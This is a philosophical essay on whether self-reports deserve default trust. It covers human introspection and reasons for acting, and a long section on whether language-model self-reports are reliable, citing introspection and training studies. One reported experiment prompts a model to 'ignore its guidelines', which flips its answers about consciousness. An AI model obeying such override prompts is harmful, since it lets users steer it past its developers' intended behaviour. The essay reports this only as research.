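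Some philosophers hold that a listener always needs positive evidence that a speaker is reliable. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who finds an alien's diary and knows nothing about how truthful aliens are or what they use diaries for. She argues that he should not believe the opening claim that tigers ate some of the crew. Barz adds that, by the same reasoning, he should not believe the alien if it writes that it is sad about the tigers.

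The priority of conscious belief seems to make no difference to whether self-reports should be trusted by default. If people may accept what others tell them unless there is reason to doubt it, Ruth's friend may believe Ruth's account of why she refused, but may equally believe her sister's. If people need positive evidence before accepting what they are told, the friend has to know something about how reliable such explanations are. A default that favours self-reports over other people's accounts would need further support.

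Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, tries to justify trusting self-reports by default. He distinguishes first-person authority from the claim that people know their own minds better than others do, and from the claim that they have a private method of knowing them. For all anyone can say in advance, introspection might be private but unreliable. Doyle thinks self-reports are distinctive because they are harder to reject than other claims. If a friend says that Tom is upset because the Houston Astros lost, a listener who knows that Tom doesn't follow baseball can reject the claim. But if the friend says that he himself wants a cup of coffee, she can't reject this just because he never drinks coffee. She also needs evidence that explains how he went wrong, such as signs that he is drunk, deceiving himself or trying to fit in. Doyle applies this rule to statements about current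 conscious states.

Doyle tests the presumption on the case of Ralph, who insists that men and women are equals but plainly treats women as inferior. According to Doyle, listeners who reject Ralph's claim can usually explain why he makes it, since sexist beliefs meet with social disapproval and he wants his peers to approve of him. Doyle adds that the presumption could survive even if listeners defeated it very often.

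In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz (2023) alters the example so that Ralph certainly doesn't believe what he says, but the evidence doesn't settle whether he is lying to keep his colleagues' respect or deceiving himself to keep his self-respect. Nobody can then give a specific explanation of his error, so under Doyle's rule everyone must take his word, which Barz finds absurd. Doyle can't fix this by requiring only evidence that some explanation exists. Every error has an explanation, so anyone with evidence that Ralph is wrong would already meet that requirement.

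Barz is right about his version of the Ralph case. A listener with overwhelming evidence that Ralph lacks the belief can reject his self-report without first learning whether he is lying or deceiving himself. The coffee example is persuasive partly because a history of refusing coffee is weak evidence about what someone wants today. The difference Doyle noticed may therefore come from how strong the evidence usually is, rather than from a special rule for rejecting self-reports.

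Barz is less convincing when he denies that self-reports deserve even somewhat more belief. Benjamin Winokur proposed that Herold has more reason to believe that Susan has a toothache if Susan says so than if Peggy says so. Barz asks what further evidence would make Herold as sure as he could be. In both cases, it would be enough to see Susan groaning and her tooth decaying, and to have a brain scan confirm her pain. Barz infers that Herold started with equal reason in both cases. But evidence strong enough to remove almost any doubt can't show that the initial doubts were equal. Susan is likely to know more about her toothache than Peggy does. Her report therefore deserves more weight, as a listener who relied on track records would agree, but this doesn't establish a default.

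### The argument from priority

Someone who accepts the priority of conscious belief might nevertheless argue for a default as follows:

1. In the basic case, a person who believes something can consciously judge that it is so and can say that she believes it.
2. A belief that its holder cannot avow is a departure from this case and needs a special explanation, such as repression or self-deception.
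3. So when a person sincerely says what she believes, she is normally right.
4. People who act for a reason normally know their reason in the way that they know their beliefs.
5. So when a person sincerely says why she acted, she is normally right.
6. A listener may assume that a case is normal unless there is evidence that it isn't.
7. So a listener may accept a sincere reason report unless there is evidence against it.

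This argument allows for mistakes and explains why a mistake about one's own mind seems to need more explanation than a mistake about the weather. It also relies on a strong version of the priority claim. Searle's Connection Principle would not be enough, because a belief could be accessible to consciousness in principle even if its holder had no practical way to report it. Even Marcus's thesis that a person who has a belief knows she has it doesn't directly establish the third step, because the listener needs to know that a person who claims a belief has it.

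### Four gaps

Even if unconscious beliefs make sense only as departures from conscious ones, they could still explain much of what people do. Similarly, nobody could counterfeit coins if there were no real ones, but counterfeits might outnumber real coins in a particular town. The word "normally" makes this easy to miss because normal cases can be the ones that set the standard or the ones that occur most often. A listener who wants to avoid false beliefs has to know what occurs most often.

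A defender can cite Davidson's argument that a speaker could not be wrong most of the time, because nobody could then interpret her. But this argument concerns everything a person says, taken together. Ruth could be wrong about most of her motives in difficult decisions and still be interpretable, because she has countless other beliefs that she could report correctly, such as that it is Tuesday or that the kettle is on. Her friend has no need to ask about the kettle, and would rely on the default mainly when asking about those motives, where Davidson's argument offers the least assurance.

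A person may also know that she believes something without knowing whether that belief caused her to act. Doyle says that if an implicit bias causes Ralph's behaviour, he may still really hold the egalitarian beliefs he claims, although they don't influence him as they should. He would then be right about his beliefs but wrong about the cause of his behaviour. Parrott's comparison with the umpire doesn't extend to causes either. An umpire's call can make a pitch a strike, but it can't determine why the batter missed.

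The defender may answer, as Marcus would, that a person who acts for a reason must see it as a reason, so Ruth must know her reasons. Seeing reasons as reasons does help her say which considerations she had in mind. But she may have had the commute, the salary and the manager's coldness in mind, and known that each counted against the job, without knowing which one led her to refuse.

The priority thesis is also easier to defend if fewer mental states count as beliefs. Marcus, for instance, excludes implicit bias. Suppose a member of a hiring committee says he marked a candidate down because she had published little. He may believe that she had published little, and know that he believes it. But a bias could still have led him to count this heavily against her while overlooking it in a man. If the bias is not a belief, the case is no exception to Marcus's thesis, but the committee still has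 a misleading explanation of the mark.

A defender of the default can reasonably say that this restriction is legitimate. People do distinguish what someone thinks from biases that affect them without their endorsement, and a theory of belief need not explain everything that moves people. Evidence of bias would also be a defeater, so the committee could set the explanation aside. But the committee doesn't know in advance which kind of state produced the mark. Defining belief more strictly makes reports of belief safer, but it leaves more behaviour for other states to explain, and a default for explaining behaviour has to cover that behaviour too.

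Finally, a sincere but mistaken report can sound exactly like an accurate one. To learn that Ruth's explanation is wrong, her friend would have to look at what else she has done, ask other people, or find out what happened at the interview. Her friend can't tell from the report alone whether it is a basic case or a departure.

The defender has a good but partial answer to this: the default was always meant to be defeasible, and reasons to doubt a report naturally come from elsewhere. A shopkeeper accepts coins without weighing them and looks closely only when something seems wrong. Parrott's work suggests that some reasons for doubt appear in the report itself. If a woman says that she must be angry, given how she slammed the door, she is describing herself as an observer would, so the listener has less reason to defer to her. However, a person who confabulates gives no such signal, since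 she offers her explanation as directly as anyone else would. The shopkeeper's habit is also sensible only if counterfeits are rare or easy to notice. People can know this because someone has tested coins, and without any such tests a lack of complaints would show very little.

### How the numbers matter

How far a defeasible default can be trusted depends on how many reports are wrong and how many of those a listener can catch. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 reports of reasons are wrong, and that a listener accepts each report unless a check counts against it. The check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 70 correct reports, so she accepts 66.5 of them on average. If it catches 20 per cent of the wrong reports, she accepts the other 24, and about 27 per cent of the reports she accepts are wrong, compared with 30 per cent if she accepted everything. If it catches 80 per cent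 of the wrong reports, she accepts only 6 of them, and about 8 per cent of the reports she accepts are wrong.

In both cases she believes people unless there is evidence against them. The results differ because wrong reports leave more evidence in one case than in the other. The results also depend on how common errors are. If only 5 of the 100 reports were wrong, about 4 per cent of the reports she accepted would be wrong even with the weaker check. If 60 were wrong, the figure would be about 24 per cent even with the better check.

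Proving that unconscious belief depends on conscious belief would not determine any of these numbers. The listener would still not know whether she was in the situation with 5 wrong reports or the one with 60. Experiments that plant a cause, or that compare stated reasons with measured decision weights, can give some indication of the real rates.

The figures also show the effect of applying Doyle's rule to reason reports, which he does not propose. Suppose the better check raises doubts about 80 per cent of the wrong reports and 5 per cent of the correct ones, but the listener can explain what went wrong in only a quarter of the doubted reports. If she has to accept the other doubted reports, about 26 per cent of all the reports she accepts will be wrong. Requiring an explanation before she rejects a report therefore removes most of the benefit of a good check.

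How much these errors matter depends on why she asked. When friends are chatting about a job that one of them turned down, an error rate of 27 per cent may do no harm, and checking every answer would be tiresome. An employer that redesigns its recruitment because candidates blame the commute has much more to lose. Trusting self-reports by default can therefore be reasonable as a way to save effort, but anyone who defends it on that basis has to say how much harm the errors do, which the priority claim also doesn't establish.

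### Different starting points

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they think much as they learn what others think, by interpreting evidence, and have no special route to their own beliefs. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech and mental images, but they must interpret that too. As Doyle points out, someone with this kind of view could accept that interpretation works better in one's own case and still deny that it works well enough to support a general claim to authority.

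If Carruthers is right, Ruth's friend should treat her explanation as the opinion of a well-placed observer. It still has value, because people often interpret one another correctly and Ruth was present throughout the decision. But her advantage depends on what evidence she had. She can say that she was looking at train times before she declined the offer, which her friend may not know. The friend has watched her drive to the climbing wall for months, however, and may have evidence as good as Ruth's about whether an hour's travel would really have put her off.

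Someone can reject the idea of hidden beliefs and still distrust self-reports, as the behavioural scientist Nick Chater does. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) he argues that there is no inner store of beliefs and motives for introspection or therapy to uncover. In his view, the brain improvises both thoughts and explanations from moment to moment, and people are fairly consistent because they draw on what they have thought and done before.

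On this view, Ruth has no unconscious belief that she would have failed at the job, but she didn't retrieve a stored reason either. She composed "the commute was too long" when her friend asked, perhaps from her memory of the timetable and her sense of what sounds reasonable. Her explanation may be accurate, since she did look at the timetable, but the absence of an unconscious belief doesn't make it so. In the argument from priority, unconscious belief is the main threat to self-reports. If Chater is right, ruling it out altogether would not make the reports any more reliable.

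Krista Lawlor's *Elusive Reasons* (2003) raises a problem for McGeer's and Parrott's appeal to agency. Lawlor considers the view that people speak with authority about their attitudes because they author those attitudes. Drawing on research in social psychology, she argues that a person can author an attitude and still lack authority when she reports it. Suppose Ruth lists the advantages and disadvantages of two flats, decides that she prefers the one near the station, and says so. She authored that preference, but her list may have left out what she likes about the other flat because it was hard to put into words. Within a week she may be spending all her time looking at photographs of the other flat. A listener who had relied on her statement would have misjudged what she was going to do, even though she decided sincerely and carefully.

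Lawlor also describes how people learn what they want by interpreting their own reactions. Barz quotes her example of Katherine, who asks herself whether she wants another child. As Katherine puts away her son's outgrown clothes, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries saying "I want another child" and feels settled. On Lawlor's account, Katherine is looking for the cause of these experiences and concludes that it is a desire for another child.

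Barz uses this example to argue that people can have evidence for what they say about their own attitudes. He also cites Brie Gertler's example of Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. Nick now regards this as a superstition, but when he imagines the salt falling, he feels a sense of doom and an urge to throw some over his shoulder, and he concludes that he must still believe it. Parrott would say that Nick and Katherine give up their claim to deference when they cite such evidence. Yet a friend would learn more from Katherine if she did cite it, because the friend could then consider whether her feelings might come from nostalgia for her son's infancy rather than a wish for another baby.

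## Does the same presumption apply to AI systems?

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant built on a language model to compare two job offers. It recommends the one nearer her home, and when she asks why, it answers that the commute is shorter. Ruth would normally believe a friend who gave this answer. Whether she should believe the assistant depends partly on whether the reasons for presuming that people are right about themselves also apply to a language model.

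### The grounds for the human presumption

Marcus holds that believers know what they believe, but Ruth can't tell from this whether the assistant is a believer. A model could report its beliefs consistently without any self-knowledge, because whatever leads it to produce "the office is nearby" will usually also lead it to produce "I believe the office is nearby". That consistency wouldn't explain why the assistant recommended the job.

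McGeer and Parrott base a speaker's authority on her power to settle her own attitudes and live up to what she says. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that language models genuinely take part in linguistic practice but lack the reflexive agency of responsible speakers. *AI assertion* makes the related claim that an entity can assert something only if those it deals with can sanction it.

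An assistant can keep to a commitment in a limited way, because any plan it states stays in the text it is processing and influences what it produces next. But Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model in effect starts afresh at each turn from the conversation history. A different model given that history would continue as if it had written the earlier replies. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If so, the commitment may belong to that entity. However, Ruth is asking about a recommendation that already exists, and a second model that took over before she asked could explain it just as fluently despite having had no part in making it.

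Davidson argued that a speaker must usually know what he means, because otherwise nobody could interpret him. A model's sentences may instead be interpretable because it learned from the writing of people who meant something. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the extreme view in its title, but allows that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. An interpreter of a model also has more evidence than its behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour as evidence, with David Lewis's, who knows all the physical facts about a person and must work out that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Researchers can come much closer to Lewis's position with a model than with Ruth, so they don't need to begin by presuming that its statements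 about itself are right.

Finally, people have long experience with one another's self-reports, and they are similar enough that experience with one person is some guide to the next. That experience doesn't automatically apply to a model because its answers sound human. Perez and Long (2023) observe in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that an AI system that has learned to imitate people may behave as they do for very different reasons. Experience with a particular model could serve instead, but developers would have to check the model's reports again after retraining it.

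*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a different presumption. It argues that the ordinary practice of treating language models as having beliefs and desires is a defeasible reason to think they do, though it urges more caution about consciousness. Ruth could accept this and conclude that the assistant believes the commute is shorter, but she would still need a reason to accept the assistant's account of why it recommended the job.

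### A dilemma for priority views

The argument from the priority of conscious belief runs into trouble whether or not the model is conscious.

Suppose the model has no conscious states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which the basic way for a mental state to be about something depends on conscious experience, and every other way derives at least partly from that one. On this theory, the model would have no beliefs of the basic kind, and any derived beliefs would need a conscious source. Searle would look for the conscious thoughts that the model's states could produce, and there would be none. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, holds that people bring their beliefs into existence by ascribing them to themselves, but she too makes consciousness the basis of all content. The remaining possible source is the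 model's users, who might give its states content by interpreting them. In that case, "I believe the commute is shorter" would not be an avowal, and an argument based on what conscious believers can avow would give Ruth no reason to trust it.

Now suppose that the model may have conscious states. Perez and Long cite a survey in which consciousness scientists were asked whether machines could be conscious, now or in the future. Over two thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes", and only 3 per cent answered "no". But the question was about machines in general, and Ruth needs evidence about this model. The most obvious evidence is what the model says about itself. Her reasoning would be circular if she used those reports to conclude that the model is conscious, and then trusted them because it is conscious.

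She could escape the circle by checking whether the model's design meets the conditions of a scientific theory of consciousness, but scientists don't agree on one. Consciousness might not be enough anyway. Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses the example of copying hieroglyphs to argue that someone can do a task consciously and purposefully even if the symbols he uses have no content for him that could be correct or incorrect.

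A defender of priority can fairly reply that the view is about what belief is and isn't meant to cover machines. The dilemma prevents anyone from using the view to justify trusting AI self-reports, but it doesn't refute the view. Nor does it show that the reports are false, since a fuel gauge can be accurate without being conscious.

### Explaining behaviour without settling consciousness

Ruth may not care whether the assistant is conscious, provided that she can find out what led to the recommendation. Chalmers's 2025 paper defends explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief and desire, to something that could be true or false. One objection is that AI systems can't have these attitudes without consciousness or a mind. Chalmers replies that researchers can define generalized attitudes that require neither. For example, a thermostat represents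 the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Chalmers treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question, and thinks it is partly verbal because "belief" covers several notions.

Chalmers argues that these attitudes are needed to explain what a system does, and that a list of the concepts active inside it would not be enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. An explanation must also distinguish a system that merely represents that lenders often refuse a certain group from one that has that outcome as a goal. Similarly, the assistant may represent the nearer job as having the shorter commute while its goal is to recommend whichever job Ruth seems to prefer. A description of its algorithm might predict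 its output better, but Chalmers thinks that it would not explain to people why the system acted.

The reply counters the claim that a system without consciousness can't have states that explain its behaviour. How well such explanations fit current models is an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations, but consider the evidence about the models' dispositions to act "not decisive". The reply doesn't restore the presumption, because a system can have a state without reporting it correctly. A thermostat, for example, has a goal and reports nothing. Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually be able to keep a running log of a system's attitudes, which he calls thought logging, but he does not assume the system's own account would match the log.

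He also considers questions that a model answers differently depending on the wording. He suggests that the model has no stable belief in these cases, though it may have beliefs relative to a context, and he compares this to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. A report that was accurate in one conversation could therefore be inaccurate in the next.

### Where a model's self-descriptions come from

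A model learns to imitate human writing, which includes fiction and philosophy about conscious machines as well as people's reports of their own feelings. Later training also shapes what a model says about itself, because developers often reward the answers that human raters prefer. Perez and Long give the example of a romantic chatbot, whose developers might encourage it to report emotions by training it to be appealing.

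In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one kind of self-description through the training of OLMo 2, a small model whose developers published its successive stages. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion words and word fragments in a large collection of text similar to what the model first learned from, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations it trained on next. The model could already continue a story about a chatbot that talks about itself, but it rarely wrote as an AI in its own voice until it trained on those conversations.

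The finished model's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 answers were denials. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were affirmations. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. Removing the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak also raised the share of affirmative answers to direct questions about inner life from 8 to 32 per cent.

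Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better evidence than the affirmations. Raters choose between pieces of text and cannot see whether the model has the state in question, so this training would not correct a false denial. The same applies to a cautious answer. Anthropic's published constitution asks its Claude models to remain uncertain about their own consciousness. Šekrst argues that such hedging, where it appears, is also a policy developers have selected.

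This is good evidence that training can produce self-descriptions without any check on the states they describe. It is narrower than the conclusion might suggest, because the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading assistants, and the questions were about inner life rather than reasons for acting. Šekrst also accepts that tracing the origin of a sentence doesn't rule out an internal state contributing to it. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, but she argues that in their case there is independent evidence that the reports depend on the states they describe.

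### When a report depends on the state

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. Their definition excludes Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, but allows its estimate of its own temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. Temperature is a useful test because human writers have no such setting, so a model can't simply copy a human report of it. Whoever runs the model also chooses the temperature each time, so the model can't have learned the current value in training.

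When researchers asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually generated text saying it had none. They got better results by asking it to write a sentence about elephants and then estimate the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, Gemini produced a plain fact about the largest land animals and the answer "LOW". At a high one, it produced stampeding hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", followed by "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model's reasoning about that style led to its report.

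In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever helped to cause his report, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that an AI system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

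They then repeated the temperature task with four newer models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model given the same prompt and sentence.

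Comșa and Shanahan offered their examples to clarify a concept and did not claim that such reports were generally accurate. Still, the new results suggest that the causal link was weak and that outsiders had access to it too. The two definitions also serve different purposes. If Ruth only wants a correct explanation, it doesn't matter whether another model could have worked it out. But if another model could, the assistant's account of itself deserves no special standing, and she might as well ask both.

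### Training models to report on themselves

Perez and Long agree that current self-reports are not evidence about a model's internal states, and they propose training models to give self-reports that are. Developers would ask a model many questions about itself whose answers they could check, such as whether it could perform a certain task, what it would reply to a given question, and which part of the text in front of it most influenced its answer. They would remove documents that describe the model from its training data and restrict its step-by-step reasoning, so that it couldn't answer by reading about itself or by studying samples of its own output. If the model also did well on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, they would then ask it about desires, pain and consciousness.

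Researchers would train one version of a model to report on itself, and a comparison version on similar questions that are not about the model, such as how accurate people or systems generally are at school mathematics. If the self-report version was much more likely to claim that it had desires, the difference would suggest that information about itself had contributed to the claim.

The main difficulty is that accuracy learned in training may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Developers can correct a model that misjudges its own uncertainty, but not one that misreports pain. Testing the model on questions left out of training shows only whether accuracy carries over from one checkable kind to another. On uncheckable questions, the model might give answers that reflect what people write or what raters like, and these could sound just as confident. *Can LLMs Introspect?*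 (2026) describes a study in which training models to report accurately what had influenced their choices also improved their reports on subjects outside the training. This is encouraging, but the improvement was again in reports that researchers could check.

Comșa and Shanahan also worry that even if the training worked, it might leave researchers with evidence of a "mysterious" faculty and no way to identify the causal links between the reports and the model's states. Perez and Long hope to find such links by examining the model's internal workings. They would also look for contradictions, such as answering "no" to "Can you feel pain?" and "yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?" Such contradictions would make the reports worthless as evidence, but they would not show that the model felt nothing, just as a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well be able to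 feel pain.

Training meant to detect a preference could also create it. If developers reward a model both for being truthful and for reporting a certain preference, the model can fully earn both rewards only by having that preference. A positive report would then reveal little about the model before training, but a negative report could still be informative, since this kind of training would make the preference more likely.

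These problems are most serious for pain and consciousness. "Why did you recommend this job?" is closer to the questions that Perez and Long would use for training, because a researcher can check the answer. If the model cites the short commute, the researcher can lengthen it in the job description, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. Developers could therefore train and test a model's explanations of its recommendations directly, without relying on accuracy to carry over to questions that nobody can check. If the assistant did well on such tests, its track record would give Ruth grounds to believe its explanation, and she would not need a presumption in its favour.

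## How reliable are reports of present experience?

Trusting self-reports by default should be safest when they describe present experience. Someone who says she has a headache doesn't need to remember anything or infer a cause. If conscious states are the basic case of self-knowledge, people who are wrong even about those can hardly claim authority about the rest of their minds. Psychologists have disagreed about the accuracy of such reports since the first psychology laboratories opened.

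### The early laboratories

Wilhelm Wundt, who founded a psychological laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, distrusted casual introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that an observer who examines a mental process from memory can't discover anything she has failed to remember, and may confuse the process with another experience she associates with it. He therefore wanted trained observers to attend to their experiences as they happened. He limited the method to simple processes, especially perception, because he thought introspection hardly disturbed them.

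Early psychologists agreed on how colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, and on the faintest stimuli that people notice. They disagreed about the structure of emotion, the effect of attention on experience, and whether people can think without any images or sensations. Oswald Külpe's group at Würzburg reported imageless thoughts, while Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that thought consists of sensory elements. Both men had studied with Wundt, and observers within each group tended to agree with one another. Albert Michotte, who had used the Würzburg method himself, pointed out that an observer may have had an image even if they don't report one afterwards.

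Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that the usual textbook history of introspection is largely a myth. In that history, psychology began as introspection, disputes like these destroyed the method, John Watson's behaviourism replaced it after 1913 because it was unreliable, and cognitive psychologists later returned to the mind with objective methods. But Wundt's laboratory mostly timed responses and collected simple judgments about stimuli, and Wundt was among the harshest critics of Titchener's and Külpe's methods. A successful textbook of 1895 hardly mentions introspection, but describes measuring the reactions of boxers and runners. Psychologists also never stopped asking people about their experiences.

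If Costall is right, critics can't simply say that psychology tried introspection and it failed. He also cites William James's view that all observation is fallible and later observations correct earlier ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfect agreement, but it's still unclear what later observation could have settled the dispute about imageless thought.

### Peripheral vision and coloured dreams

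In 2011 Schwitzgebel wrote that introspection of current experience is "frequently and massively mistaken". For example, many people think they see a broad scene in clear detail, with haze only at the edges. When Schwitzgebel asked people to notice how clear things looked away from the point they were looking at, most eventually concluded that clarity fell off sharply within a few degrees. He and other critics put the clear region at one or two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. The eyes move several times a second, so whatever a person wonders about is usually clear by the time she checks.

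Schwitzgebel's argument against trusting introspection itself relies on introspection. He believes people discover the truth when they attend more carefully, so he must think some careful reports are right. His argument therefore counts against reports by untrained people, even patient ones, but not against all reports.

His other example is dreaming. In questionnaires from 1933 and 1942, 26 and 29 per cent of people said they dreamed in colour. The figure rose from the 1960s, when most films were in colour, and reached 81 per cent in Schwitzgebel's 2003 questionnaire. He thinks films are unlikely to have changed the dreams themselves. If the dreams stayed the same, many people in at least one of these periods were wrong about them.

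Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, replies that most of these people were not introspecting. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about her dreams relies on memory, whereas introspection covers only present or just-past experience. When some researchers woke people during REM sleep and asked them at once, people described 62 to 89 per cent of their dreams as containing colour. Schwitzgebel cites a 1915 study that woke people at random times and collected more reports of grey dreams than coloured ones. But REM sleep makes up only 20 to 25 per cent of the night, so most of those reports probably didn't come straight after a dream.

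This is a good defence of introspection, but it makes memory look less reliable. The 1942 and 2003 results both came from questionnaires and differ by more than 50 percentage points, so the move to waking people in the laboratory can't explain the whole change. Reports of why someone acted usually depend on memory too.

Peels has two replies about peripheral vision. The first is that people do have each of the clear glimpses and are wrong only in thinking that they have them all at once, and nobody claims that people can time their experiences to a fraction of a second. The second is that the whole scene does seem clear to them at once, and they are right that it seems so. He replies similarly to experiments on change blindness, in which viewers fail to notice that a building has grown by a quarter or that two men have swapped hats. He says the viewers are wrong about the picture but right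 that they experienced no change.

The reply works for the hats, because the viewers were wrong about the picture. It is less convincing for peripheral vision, where the question was about the experience itself. If the scene seems clear to people whenever they believe it does, then Schwitzgebel's subjects were right before the exercise, yet most of them concluded afterwards that they had been wrong.

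### Faint lights, mental images and echoes

Anthony Marcel asked people to signal when they felt that a light had come on, by blinking, pressing a button or saying "yes". In the early trials they signalled 65 per cent of the real changes by blinking but only 55 per cent by voice. They often answered "yes" with an eye and "no" with a finger on the same trial. When asked to guess instead, they signalled 88 per cent by blinking and 80 per cent by voice, with fewer false alarms. Peels points out that the change was so slight or brief that people would have trouble reporting it by any method. He also suggests that preparing to blink may make a person more likely to experience the light. That could explain differences between trials, but it doesn't explain two conflicting answers at once, unless part of the person had the experience and part did not.

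For a study published in 1880, Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table. Some described vivid scenes, while others said they saw nothing. Schwitzgebel argues that if these reports were accurate, people with vivid images should do better at tasks such as imagining a shape rotating. He lists 21 studies that found no such relation, 10 that found one and 13 with mixed results. Peels considers this record too mixed to support a conclusion, and sees no reason why vivid colours should help anyone rotate a shape. He adds that people cannot compare their own images with anyone else's, so two people with similar images may describe them differently. This explains the missing correlation without assuming that introspection is inaccurate, but it also means that calling an image vivid tells a listener little about it.

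Blindfolded people can use reflected sound to judge roughly how far away a wall is, although most would deny having any such experience. Peels answers that their denial expresses a general belief about what humans can do, which few people reach by introspecting.

### Introspecting a thing and introspecting a fact

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, offer a more general defence. They distinguish introspecting a thing, as when a woman attends to her hunger, from introspecting a fact, such as that she is hungry or that her hunger is mild. To introspect a fact, she must classify the feeling with others that she isn't having now. But someone eating her first oyster can attend to the taste before she has any concept for it.

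Giustina and Kriegel argue that errors come from how people classify their experiences. A dental patient may take the feeling in a numbed tooth for a dull pain, and later realise that it is only pressure. The feeling need not have changed, since he may have put it in the wrong category. Someone who drinks from an Orangina can that secretly contains chocolate milk may be too surprised to say what she tastes, though she is aware of the taste. Giustina and Kriegel challenge critics to find a case in which the awareness itself is at fault.

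They also argue that introspecting an experience may be infallible, but only if their theory of consciousness is true. On that theory, a person's awareness of an experience is part of the experience and determines how it feels, so the awareness can't misrepresent how the experience feels.

None of this helps a listener much. Giustina and Kriegel accept that people can directly express only what they introspect as a fact, so a woman who tells a friend she is hungry has already applied a concept to her experience, which is the step at which errors occur. Their challenge is also hard to meet, because any mistaken report contains a concept to which the error could be attributed.

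### Reports as measurements

If many errors come from classifying, researchers might reduce them by collecting reports more carefully, as Jack and Roepstorff argue in *Why Trust the Subject?* (2003). Casual interviews at the end of an experiment produce inconsistent answers because nobody has controlled what people attended to, when, or what terms they use to describe it. Jack and Roepstorff add that psychologists already depend on introspection when they think of hypotheses, work out what a task demands or object to a colleague's paper. This is a reason to study introspection properly, though a good source of hypotheses isn't necessarily a good way to confirm them.

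In a 1978 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hamilton and Sanford checked people's reports of how they had made a judgement against their response times. They asked people whether pairs of letters were in alphabetical order, then how they had decided. When people said the answer had come automatically, they had responded quickly however far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, such as L, M, N, O for the pair M and O, their response times matched the length of the run.

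To validate an instrument, researchers need to know whether it gives the same reading under the same conditions, whether it measures the right property, and how close its readings come to the true value. They can directly observe only whether the readings repeat, and a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high will pass that test.

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists solved this problem for temperature. Their first instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. They then found fixed points, such as the boiling point of water under specified conditions, so that different instruments could agree. Next they worked out the scale between these points, and then extended it beyond them. They assumed throughout that a thing has only one temperature at a time, so two conflicting readings couldn't both be right.

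Dark pessimism is the view that introspective reports can't go through a similar process, and so will never settle the main disputes about consciousness. On this view, people can probably tell which of two experiences is clearer, as the first instruments could tell which of two objects was hotter. But reports seem to lack fixed points. Suppose a triangle appears on a screen for a twentieth of a second. A viewer who only has to say whether anything appeared will do well and probably call her experience clear. If she has to say whether it was a triangle or a square, she will do worse and probably call the same experience less clear. Elizabeth Irvine, whose work Peels cites, argues that people always judge clarity relative to some aim or task. Even the point at which they report no experience depends on how hard the task is and how motivated they are.

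Some details of an experience may be indefinite. Someone who imagines a house may be unable to say how many windows it has because the image contains no definite number. If so, conflicting reports about the number of windows would not show that introspection had gone wrong.

Researchers could check reports against behaviour or brain activity. But different theories of consciousness support different checks, so choosing one means taking a side in the dispute that the reports were supposed to settle. Researchers also tend to reject a report when it conflicts with the other measure. Dark pessimists conclude that a report adds little even when it agrees with the other measure.

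The triangle example assumes that the same flash produces the same experience in both tasks, but perhaps the triangle really looks less clear to someone who is struggling to identify it. Pain researchers generally don't let any behavioural or physiological measure override what a patient says about her current pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hamilton and Sanford could check the reports they collected against response times without first adopting a theory of consciousness. As Costall observes, if there were nothing else to check reports against, nobody could know that they were unreliable. Dark pessimism is most convincing about using reports to decide where consciousness begins, and less so about reports of what someone was thinking during a task.

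Jack and Roepstorff add that a failed check doesn't always discredit the report. Psychologists expected people with vivid memories of a picture to remember it more accurately, but found they didn't. Many concluded that the reports of vividness were worthless, but the expectation could be wrong instead, since a memory can be both vivid and inaccurate. In a related experiment on images that were hard to see, reported vividness rose and fell with a rhythm of electrical activity over the visual part of the brain, even when people misidentified the image.

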